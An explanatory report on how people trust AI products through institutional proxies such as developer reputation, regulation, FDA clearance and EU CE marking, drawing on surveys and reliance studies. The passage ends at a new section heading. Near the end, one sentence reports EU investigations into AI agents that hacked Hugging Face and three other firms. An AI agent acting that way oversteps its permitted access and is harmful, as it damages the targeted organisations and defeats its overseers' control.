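# Trust by institutional proxy and reliance on AI products

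## Judging a product one cannot test

Trust by institutional proxy means judging a product by the organisations behind it. Someone who cannot test a medicine, a car seat or an AI system infers how it will behave from who made it, who regulates it or what mark it carries. This is mostly sensible, since nobody has time to test everything they use. But the inference is only as reliable as the connection between the organisation and the product's behaviour, which users of AI products usually know little about.

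A person with high blood pressure and a sore back asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their usual tablets. The chatbot replies that a few days should be fine. The person can act on the answer or first spend perhaps ten minutes checking it with a medical source or a pharmacist. Skipping the check does no harm if the answer is right but could do considerable harm if it is wrong. The person does not know how often the chatbot errs about drug combinations, and a wrong answer would read as smoothly as a right one. But they may know that a famous company built the chatbot or that their employer supplies it, and they may suppose that someone regulates such products. A developer's reputation, a regulator's approval or a certifier's mark is an institutional proxy when a person uses it in place of evidence about how the product behaves.

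### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Trust in this sense is a state of the truster, distinct from the other party's trustworthiness, which Mayer and colleagues divide into ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts). Ability is specific to a domain, so a company may deserve trust as a maker of search engines and much less as a source of advice on drugs. They also observe that early in a relationship, people can learn about the other party's integrity from third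 parties. People use institutional proxies in the same situation, when they have had few direct dealings with a company.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines and separated trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour such as following an AI answer. Either can easily occur without the other. Our person may distrust the chatbot and follow it anyway because the pharmacy has closed, or trust it and still ring the pharmacist out of habit. Lee and See list lack of time, the effort of using the system and confidence in one's own judgement among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance.

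Lee and See describe cases of both too much trust in automation and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They add two finer requirements. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between better and worse systems, and specificity is how far it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. Specificity seems the harder of the two for anyone judging by proxy. A chatbot's brand name covers everything it does, from correcting spelling to advising on combining medicines, but its accuracy may differ greatly between those tasks.

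The corresponding term for behaviour is calibrated reliance, which means following a system when it is right and checking or rejecting what it says when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following it more than its quality warrants.

### When trust is warranted

Trust can match a product's quality by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. The paper proposes measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The change shows how much of the trust was warranted. Its example is a prediction tool with an attractive interface. A good interface and a good model tend to go together, since a generous budget may pay for both. But if users trust the tool because of its interface, making the model worse would not change their trust, so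 that trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise says that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust is always in something specific, which they call a contract. For example, a person can trust a chatbot to keep a conversation private but not to know about drug interactions.

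Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust arises when a person understands how the system reasons and finds that this matches their idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor justifies a claim by citing respectable studies. The person with the sore back mostly can't form this kind of trust, because even a simple and fully visible model gives no intrinsic trust to someone who doesn't know what sound reasoning about the subject looks like. Extrinsic trust rests on evidence about behaviour, as when a doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with demanding examinations. For AI, Jacovi and colleagues list expert opinion, records of performance in real use, and test sets with known answers.

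Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". They say it requires a trustworthy system and an evaluation that only a trustworthy system could pass. A layperson who defers to an expert's verdict no longer has to judge the system, but must decide which experts deserve belief. The formal account does not explain how to judge the people and organisations behind a verdict.

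Jacovi and colleagues' definition of "warranted" trust also does not cover trust that comes from the developer, which they treat as indirect trust between people. Still, the causal question behind their test seems worth asking of any proxy. If the chatbot had been worse at drug questions, would the company's reputation have suffered, or would the certifier have withheld its mark? If a proxy would have stayed the same, the user learns nothing from it about how well the chatbot answers drug questions.

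### Routes from an institution to a product

Marketing and information-systems researchers call it trust transfer when a person bases their initial trust in something unknown on its relationship to something they already trust. Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, had people shop for a laptop using a computing magazine's site, which people tended to trust, and the site of a vendor they had never heard of. In a pretest with 114 usable responses, people who saw a link between the sites believed more strongly that the two organisations dealt with each other than people who saw none. Labelling the link a partnership strengthened that belief more than labelling it an advertisement. The stronger the belief, the more people trusted the vendor, and the more they trusted it, the more they intended to buy. The link gave them no information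 about the laptops, so a perceived connection can transfer trust even when no one has examined the product.

AI users today can most easily judge a product they cannot test by its developer's reputation. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that 54% of people who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it placed it among their three most trusted platforms; for Gemini the figure was 60%. People came to trust less famous assistants only by using them. To rely on reputation, a person must believe that the company's skill in its known products extends to this one, and that the company has enough to lose from bad answers to prevent them.

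Reputation may count for less once people have tried the product. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, reputation correlated only weakly with trust (0.23) and had no effect once the analysis included perceived competence, ease of use and other qualities. McKnight and colleagues, in *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals*, found a similar pattern with a web business. Advertising its reputation built trust at the start, but the perceived quality of the site then became the main influence.

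Experience can correct a customer's trust in a shop fairly well, but it may not do the same for a chatbot, because users always see how fluent an answer is and only sometimes learn whether it is accurate. Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that much of the trust in chatbots comes from fluent language, human-like cues and quick, confident replies, whereas operators of industrial automation calibrate their trust through training, certification and repeated verification. If this is right, an institutional proxy for a chatbot has to compete with the impression the chatbot itself makes.

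Regulation works differently, because the person need not know anything about the company. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, whoever the individual is. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, writing about web businesses, call this institution-based trust, a sense that the situation is normal and that protective structures are in place. The person asking about ibuprofen would have to believe that rules exist for chatbots that discuss medicines, that the rules concern accuracy, and that somebody enforces them. A vague feeling that the product would not otherwise be on the market can replace all three beliefs.

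A third-party certificate is a certifier's statement that a product or organisation met a standard, usually after an audit, which is an examination against stated criteria. Users mostly encounter it as a mark, a symbol or short label that represents the certificate. This route to trust depends on the most beliefs. The user must believe that the certifier is competent, and honest even though the company it examines may be paying it. They must also believe that the standard concerns the risk they care about, and that the certificate's scope, meaning the product, version, use and risk it covers, includes their case. A data security certificate could be sound and still have no bearing on ibuprofen. A mark also does not always prompt trust. The web business that gained from advertising its reputation gained nothing significant from displaying a seal for privacy or from a professional association.

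Finally, trust can come from whoever supplies the product. Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, found that a picture of a building on a seller's website, which tied the seller to ordinary shopping, increased people's stated intention to buy from it. An employer who gives staff a chatbot, or a clinic that puts one on its booking page, plausibly increases trust in it in the same way. The user must believe that the supplier chose the product carefully and for this use, because an employer who picked a chatbot for drafting emails has not vouched for its medical advice.

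All these routes involve assumed vetting, the belief that someone competent has checked the product, held without knowing whether or how they did. *Conditional Values* (2026) warns against treating trust in companies, in regulators and in an AI system's competence as one quantity, and cites work by Molina and Sundar in which distrust of humans, under some conditions, increased trust in AI. A person may turn to a chatbot because they have given up on institutions.

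### How to measure calibration

People's answers about how much they trust a system are easy to collect but are a poor guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between stated trust and reliance among 300 participants. Measuring how often people follow advice, however accurately, also doesn't show whether they follow it at the right times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this and found no agreed method.

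The clearest proposal comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two ratios describe the rest:

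- **Switching ratio** (their "relative AI reliance"): among cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
- **Holding ratio** (their "relative self-reliance"): among cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person holds firm.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and perfectly calibrated reliance would score 1 on each. As an example with invented numbers, suppose our person asks the chatbot ten yes-or-no health questions, noting their own answer to each one first. Later, a second person starts with the same answers and gets the same advice, but sees a certifier's mark on the screen and follows the chatbot every time.

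| First answer and advice | Cases | Right at the end, no mark | Right at the end, with mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, advice right | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Person right, advice wrong | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The mark raises the switching ratio from 3/4 to 1 and lowers the holding ratio from 1/3 to 0. Both people finish with six right answers, because the mark corrects one answer and makes another wrong. Researchers who counted only final accuracy would conclude that the mark did nothing, while those who counted only agreement with the AI would see a rise from eight cases to ten and might call it a gain in trust. Perfect switching and holding would have produced nine right answers. Only checking could have caught the tenth, where the person and the chatbot made the same mistake.

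How much a low holding ratio matters depends on how often the advice is wrong. This chatbot was wrong in four cases out of ten. Had it been wrong in one out of a hundred, following it every time would have been a good policy for most people. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a person who cannot detect a system's errors does best to always follow it if it is better than they are on average, and never follow it if it is worse. A layperson with a medical question and no time to check the answer is in roughly that position. A certificate might give them useful information about the system's average performance, but not about which particular answers are wrong.

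The effect of encouraging people to trust an AI also depends on how much they already rely on it, and experiments differ on this. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews, with advice that was deliberately wrong half the time. Those who saw the advice without explanations switched to correct advice in only 29.6% of the cases where they should have, and resisted wrong advice in 71.9%. They relied too little on good advice, so encouragement to trust the AI might have helped them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which used a related measure, participants who saw no explanations corrected wrong advice only 40% of the time, so the same encouragement would be more dangerous. The experimental method may also change the reliance it measures, since Spillner and colleagues found that making people commit to a first answer increased over-reliance in their task, though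 some earlier experiments had found the opposite.

Audits and certificates would give AI users another proxy for quality besides the company's name and the supplier's choice. This could help people match their reliance to the product's quality, so that they switch to its advice more often when it is right and keep their own answer when it is wrong. It could also lead them to rely on the product more than its quality warrants.

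## What people assume has been checked in AI products

Many people who use AI for decisions about money assume they have protections that do not exist. On 24 July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the UK's financial compensation scheme or its ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. Yet 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information.

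Some of the 44% may have been less mistaken than they appear, because they may have had in mind a tool set up specifically to give financial advice. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but it says that such a tool would probably fall within its remit.

### Why people who expect errors may not check

Some respondents must have thought that regulation covers AI's financial information while also knowing that the information can be wrong. The two shares, 44% and 73%, add up to 117%, so at least 17% of respondents held both views (assuming everyone answered both questions). By the same arithmetic, at least 24% agreed both that users need to check the sources an AI cites (86%) and that it is fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output (38%).

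Such a person need not be confused. Knowing that AI errs tells them roughly how likely a wrong answer is, but whether checking is worth the trouble also depends on who would bear the loss. Suppose that checking costs *c* in time and effort and would reliably catch an error. The answer is wrong with probability *p*, acting on a wrong answer would lose an amount *L*, and the person expects to recover a fraction *r* of any loss. Then checking is worthwhile if

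*c* < *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*

Suppose an AI's answer has a 5% chance (*p*) of being wrong, an error would lose the user £1,000, and checking takes £20 worth of time. A user who expects no compensation faces an expected loss of £50 and should check, while one who expects to get 80% of the money back faces an expected loss of £10 and might reasonably skip the check, even though both agree on how often the AI errs. Belief in regulation could also lower a user's estimate of *p*, if they suppose that a regulator would have removed the worst products from the market.

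If this is right, reminding people that AI makes mistakes will do little for those who wrongly expect compensation, because most of them probably already know this. Telling them that they would bear the loss might do more. Some support for this comes from *Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI* (2024), a qualitative study of 45 people from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators, including the FCA. Participants saw imaginary cases of people using AI for financial and debt advice, with different notices attached. Warnings that users were responsible for the final outcome made participants pause and see more need to check, while notices that regulation was in place made them more confident that the outputs would be accurate.

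The same study gives the best description of how people come to assume that AI products are regulated. Most participants had never thought about whether anyone regulates generative AI. When the question came up, they relied on what they knew about the sector and reasoned that because finance is heavily regulated, an AI tool that gives financial advice must be too. They expected the organisation offering the tool to answer for its mistakes, and some expected it to refund their losses, as banks sometimes do after fraud. Nobody had told them that any of this applied to AI. The study had only 45 participants, so it cannot show how common such reasoning is, and they were describing what they would do in hypothetical cases.

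### Who assumes protection

Larger surveys suggest that most people in the UK do not assume they are protected. The DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 4,000 UK internet users in January 2025. When asked which bodies regulate generative AI, 32% said there was no regulation. Only 29% were confident that AI tools were well regulated, and only 22% were confident that people could get compensation if something went wrong.

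But the people who assume they are protected tend to be those who use AI most readily. The DRCF's researchers sorted respondents into five groups by use of AI and attitudes to it. In the keenest group, the Confident Embracers (18% of the sample), 76% were confident in regulation and 54% in compensation. The young investors in the FCA's July survey probably resemble this group more than they do the general public, which may explain much of the difference between the two surveys.

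The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, which reports a survey the research firm Yonder carried out in April 2026, shows the pattern more clearly. Yonder asked 5,026 people, representative of UK adults with a bank account, what they could do if they took investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT and something went wrong. The correct answer was that they had no formal route to put it right, and the wrong answers were a right to have the firm consider their complaint fairly and a right to go to the ombudsman.

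| Group | Correct: no formal route | Chose at least one wrong route | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| People who have used AI | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| People who use AI for personal finance | 39% | 41% | 20% |

People who used AI for their finances gave the correct answer about as often as everyone else, but they were much less likely to say that they didn't know and much more likely to be wrong. False beliefs were therefore most common among the people who could lose money because of them. Perhaps using the tools for financial matters makes them seem like financial services, with the usual protections. Or perhaps people who already believe in the protections are more willing to use the tools.

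It is harder to say whether these people check less. Among those who had used AI when choosing a financial product, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, told Yonder that they had compared its advice with other information. No more than a quarter said that they had followed its suggestion. In the DRCF's 2025 survey, only 13% of Confident Embracers had never used any of the listed ways of checking or probing an AI's output, compared with 21% of all users. This may count against the idea that assuming protection makes people careless, but Confident Embracers also use AI more and so have had more occasions to check, and the survey did not ask how often anyone did so. Checks also differ in quality. The most common was asking the AI a clarifying question or rephrasing the prompt (26%), while only 14% of users had ever checked whether its references were genuine. By comparison, 86% of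 young investors told the FCA that they understood the need to check sources, though the two samples differ.

### Health, privacy and children's products

In health, the evidence on assumed protection comes from much smaller studies and mostly concerns privacy. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) interviewed 21 people who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Seven wrongly believed that rules such as HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, covered these conversations. One reasoned that a chatbot with access to a database of research should also have access to "the same procedures and laws". Another equated ChatGPT with a licensed professional. As with financial advice, people seem to have assumed that the rules for human professionals also apply to a machine doing a similar job. HIPAA binds particular healthcare providers and their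 business associates, and most chatbot companies are neither. Even if it applied, it would protect users' privacy but wouldn't make the advice more accurate.

Such mistakes can affect what people disclose. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because the conversations felt private. But courts can subpoena those conversations, and companies' terms of service let them share the data and train models on it.

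The DRCF asked 4,000 respondents who is currently held accountable when someone is harmed by following misleading health advice from an AI. Roughly a quarter each named the developer, the host of the tool and the user, 18% said nobody, and 27% did not know. These answers suggest widespread uncertainty more than a widespread false belief.

Users who know whether their AI assistant trains on their conversations seem to be more careful. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, about 60% of US users did not know this, although more than 80% were concerned about how companies use their data. Of five protective measures, such as using temporary chats and deleting their history, those who knew used 0.34 more on average than otherwise similar users who didn't. An extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. People who care about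 privacy may both read the policy and change their settings, so the knowledge may not have caused the caution.

All these studies examine people's own use of AI. They do not measure what parents assume about an AI toy or a homework app. Parents might well carry over expectations from ordinary toys, as investors do from banks.

### Wanting regulation, assuming it and assuming a test

Surveys on AI regulation often don't distinguish between three beliefs: that governments should regulate AI, that somebody already regulates it, and that somebody has tested the particular product a person is using. The person asking a chatbot about ibuprofen could hold any one of these without the others. Only the third is assumed vetting in the full sense.

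Plenty of evidence shows that people want regulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of Americans said that federal rules on AI would not go far enough, against 27% who said they would go too far. But only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 54% globally and 81% in Singapore.

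Assumed vetting cannot be the whole explanation of why people use AI, because people can use it without believing that anyone oversees it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that, in the same survey, 67% distrusted the government's regulation of AI and 59% distrusted the companies. Many Americans must therefore use products that they think neither the government nor the maker can vouch for. Some presumably find chatbots useful enough to accept the risk, or use them only where mistakes do little harm.

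The DRCF asked people how confident they were that AI tools "are being well regulated". Someone who thinks no rules exist and someone who thinks the rules are bad would both say they were not confident. The FCA's July figure of 44% measures more directly whether people believe regulation exists.

But neither question shows whether people think anyone has tested the product. A young investor might believe that the law covers AI's financial information without thinking that an official has ever examined ChatGPT's answers about pensions. Even where regulation exists, it would be doubtful to assume that someone has tested the product. As the DRCF explains, the FCA regulates the conduct of financial firms whatever technology they use, and does not regulate generative AI directly. A bank's chatbot could therefore fall under the FCA's rules without the FCA having tested any of its answers. Laws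 vary a good deal in what they require anyone to examine. Experiments that record how people rate AI products with no label may give more direct evidence of assumed vetting.

### Trust in the developer

People might also rely on a developer's name when they don't know what has been checked. Participants in the DRCF's 2024 study used the reputation of the company offering a tool as a quick sign of whether to trust it, though some trusted a well-known firm to give accurate information but suspected that it would steer them towards its own products. When Yonder asked people what would make them more likely to use AI for managing money, 30% put a proven record of accuracy among their top three reasons, while only 13% included an offer from a financial provider they already trusted. These are self-reports, and people may underestimate how much a familiar name influences them.

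*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, a survey of 1,999 US users in June 2026, compares trust among people who have used an assistant with trust among people who have only heard of it. Anthropic's Claude was among the three most trusted platforms for 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it, and for 76% of its users. This 35-percentage-point gap was the largest for any platform; ChatGPT's was 24. Experience may have corrected a reputation that was too low, but people who trust a platform are also more likely to choose it, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

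The shares among non-users are also less impressive than they sound. Respondents had heard of about six of the eight platforms on average. Someone who picked three of six names at random would include any given one half the time, so ChatGPT's 54% is barely above chance and Gemini's 60% only somewhat above it. A famous name seems to modestly increase trust in a product before people use it, but it may be a poor guide to what they will think later. Gemini did better than ChatGPT among people who had not used them, but of the 1,081 respondents who ranked both, 60% put ChatGPT higher.

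Reputation seemed to matter even less in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, where it had no effect on students' trust once the analysis included other qualities. But the study is a poor test of the proxy. All 115 students rated the same famous product, so the study could not show how they would have treated the same answers from an unknown company. The analysis also adjusted for perceived expertise. If a good reputation works by making people think the product is expert, that adjustment would remove the proxy's effect.

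Trust in a government can also carry over to AI products made in its country. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China, many of them students, between February and April 2025. All had recently used both a domestic and a foreign AI product. Respondents rated DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and ChatGPT on five-point scales for cognitive and affective trust. Cognitive trust is a judgement that the system is competent and reliable, while affective trust is an emotional bond that includes willingness to share feelings and ideas with it. The survey also measured trust in the government, particularly in its handling of AI.

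| Trust in government | Cognitive trust: DeepSeek | Cognitive trust: ChatGPT | Affective trust: DeepSeek | Affective trust: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

Among people with little trust in the government, DeepSeek had almost no advantage over ChatGPT. Among those with a lot, it led by 0.19 points on cognitive trust (believing the product competent) and 0.43 on affective trust (confiding in it). Huang and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about institutions shape how they see AI products. But people who trusted the government more also trusted ChatGPT more, although China restricts access to it. Confidence in Chinese regulators can hardly explain that, so some of the pattern probably reflects people who are more trusting in general or who give higher ratings to everything. Only the growth in DeepSeek's lead,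 about 0.2 points on cognitive trust and 0.3 on affective trust, is good evidence that trust in the government carries over to a domestic product.

Reputation can be quite specific. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* used Claude for almost everything to do with mental health because of ChatGPT's reputation and because they thought Anthropic protected users' data better. They had a reason tied to the risk that worried them, not just a general impression that the company was good.

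### Does FDA approval serve as a proxy?

*Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan, is the closest study of what official approval means to people who encounter AI. In 2023 the researchers asked 982 US adults to imagine that they had diabetes and that their doctor used an AI tool to look for signs of eye disease in their scans. Of these, 67% said it was "fairly" or "very" true that the tool's approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, was important to them.

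People who were more comfortable with the tool were more likely to call FDA approval important. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought comfortable people would feel less need for protection. Each step up a four-point comfort scale multiplied the odds of calling approval important by 1.44, which would raise a 67% chance to about 75%. Carmona Clavijo and colleagues suggest that even people who are comfortable with AI may be using FDA approval as a proxy for the tool's safety and effectiveness.

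That reading can mean two things. One is that approval substitutes for people's own confidence in the tool, but then those with the least confidence should have wanted approval most, and they did not. The other is assumed vetting, in which people felt comfortable because they assumed that the FDA had approved the tool. Comfort and the importance of approval would then rise together, as they did. But respondents were not asked whether they believed the tool had approval, so the survey cannot show that this belief made them comfortable.

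A simpler explanation that fits about as well is that some people trust institutions in general and so value the FDA's judgement, while others expect little from any institution. People who were comfortable with hospitals or private companies making the tool, and people who trusted organisations to share health data responsibly, also cared more about approval. Republicans, Black respondents and Hispanic respondents cared less. Some respondents may also agree with most statements put to them. Consistent with either possibility, the odds ratio for comfort fell from 2.41 when the researchers looked at comfort alone to 1.44 once they accounted for the other answers and respondents' backgrounds.

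So the Michigan result is weak evidence that approval serves as a proxy. It also concerns a tool that a doctor uses on a patient's behalf, and it measures what people say matters to them, not what they would do. In a better test, researchers would tell a randomly chosen group that the tool had FDA approval and tell everyone else that it did not, then record who acted on its result without asking for a second opinion.

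## What approvals, audits and certificates for AI actually check

LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, is a real counterpart to the eye-disease tool that the Michigan researchers asked people to imagine. It looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. According to the FDA's 2018 announcement, the maker had tested it on images from 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It correctly identified 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. People who took the FDA's permission as evidence of the tool's accuracy would have been about right.

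Much of the vetting of AI products examines things like a product's resemblance to an older one, its data security or its maker's procedures, rather than how often the product is wrong.

### Clearance and approval by the FDA

The FDA authorises AI medical devices by three main routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show with scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, as LumineticsCore did. For the third route, 510(k) clearance, the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use and be as safe and effective as the old one, despite any differences in technology. The old device may have reached the market by comparison with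 a still older one.

Almost all AI medical devices take the 510(k) route. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list on 5 September 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) had 510(k) clearance, 40 had come through De Novo and 21 had premarket approval. When patients hear that an AI device is "FDA approved", that is therefore usually untrue. Even specialists use the word loosely. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) applies it to the whole list in its title, though it notes that most devices went through 510(k). Under US rules, however, makers commit misbranding if they imply that clearance amounts to official approval.

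An AI device can also be cleared without evidence of how it affects patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and researchers had evaluated only 3 for outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

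Makers often test the other devices on stored scans with known diagnoses, which can measure accuracy fairly well without a registered trial. Some do more than they have to. The maker of EyeArt, another eye-disease tool, ran a clinical trial even though it could cite IDx-DR as its older equivalent. But an accurate reading doesn't always help the patient, because doctors may ignore it or treat disease that would never have caused harm. Clearance seems to be reasonable evidence that a device does a stated task about as well as an accepted older one, but weak evidence that using it improves anyone's health.

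Patients see little of this. The FDA has no mark for cleared devices, and few patients would think to consult its public list, which the agency calls incomplete.

### Health chatbots that fall outside

None of this helps someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about ibuprofen. Under US law, a product's status as a medical device depends largely on whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA also does not review low-risk wellness products, such as apps for sleep or stress, if their makers make no claims about disease. But a company that sold a chatbot as a treatment for depression would need FDA authorisation.

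Two chatbots could therefore give the same person the same answer about ibuprofen, and the FDA could oversee only one of them because their makers described them differently. A statement such as "not intended for diagnosis" helps keep a product outside the FDA's remit, but a user could easily mistake it for just a routine caution, like a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

The rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. Because the discussion paper concerns medical devices, it would not by itself extend the rules to a chatbot that isn't one.

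### CE marking under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It uses the CE mark, which Europeans know from toys and electrical goods. A maker uses the mark to declare that its product complies with EU law. The European Commission says on its *AI Act* page that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer", but for many high-risk systems, the company that makes the system will also judge whether it complies.

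| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or scoring credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, which is sometimes the provider alone | 2 August 2028 |
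| General-purpose chatbots with no high-risk purpose | Nobody; the Act gives them no CE mark | Not applicable |

The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who assesses the listed uses. The outside assessors are notified bodies, which are organisations designated by a national authority. The dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also confirmed that makers of regulated products do not have to hire a notified body just because they add AI, as long as the law on the product allows self-assessment and they have applied standards that cover the Act's requirements.

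In a self-assessment, the provider examines its own quality management, technical documentation and development process. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps, none of which involves anyone outside the company. The provider checks its system against the Act's requirements, including those for risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a figure, but the provider must state the level in the instructions for use. A careful buyer could learn more from that statement than from the mark.

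Even when a company assesses its own system, national authorities can investigate that system after it goes on sale, and the company can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover if it breaks the Act's rules. How much this improves honesty presumably depends on how likely companies think they are to be caught.

Official standards would also give companies something more definite to assess themselves against. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline reports that by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on how AI providers manage quality. If the high-risk rules applied today, makers of biometric systems would probably need a notified body to assess them, because they would lack the standards required to assess themselves.

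Most of these differences are hard for a user to see. According to the European Commission's *Article 48* page, a notified body's identification number follows the CE mark if that body took part in the assessment. The mark itself looks the same either way. It also covers other EU laws, so an AI medical device can carry a CE mark today that reflects only the rules on medical devices. After the new dates, companies won't need a new certificate to keep selling high-risk systems of a type and model that was already on the market, as long as the design stays the same. A buyer in 2029 could therefore find two similar devices with the same mark, only one of which had to meet the AI Act's requirements.

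The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing and certification companies, has warned that a planned reform of EU medical device law would reduce independent checks on medical AI and create exemptions from the AI Act. Its members sell such checks and have an interest in keeping them compulsory, but the concern is reasonable for devices whose errors patients cannot detect.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

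A chatbot can fall outside the high-risk rules while the model behind it still falls under a separate part of the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for companies that make general-purpose models. Its powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

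The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and any access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot see what the evaluators are doing. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

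The Commission's power to inspect models is potentially much stronger than self-assessment, but a company can release a model without the Commission having evaluated it, and users see no mark showing whether it has. The Commission can also examine only a limited number of models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that its AI Office had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance.

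The first cases concern security. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that investigations of the two companies could open within the month, over AI agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms. Such an investigation could matter a great deal for public safety without showing how well either company's chatbot answers questions about medicines.

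Under the Act's transparency rules, users see a notice when they are dealing with AI and this is not obvious. Such a label does not show whether the content is accurate, as policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald told Soares.

### Certificates for the organisation

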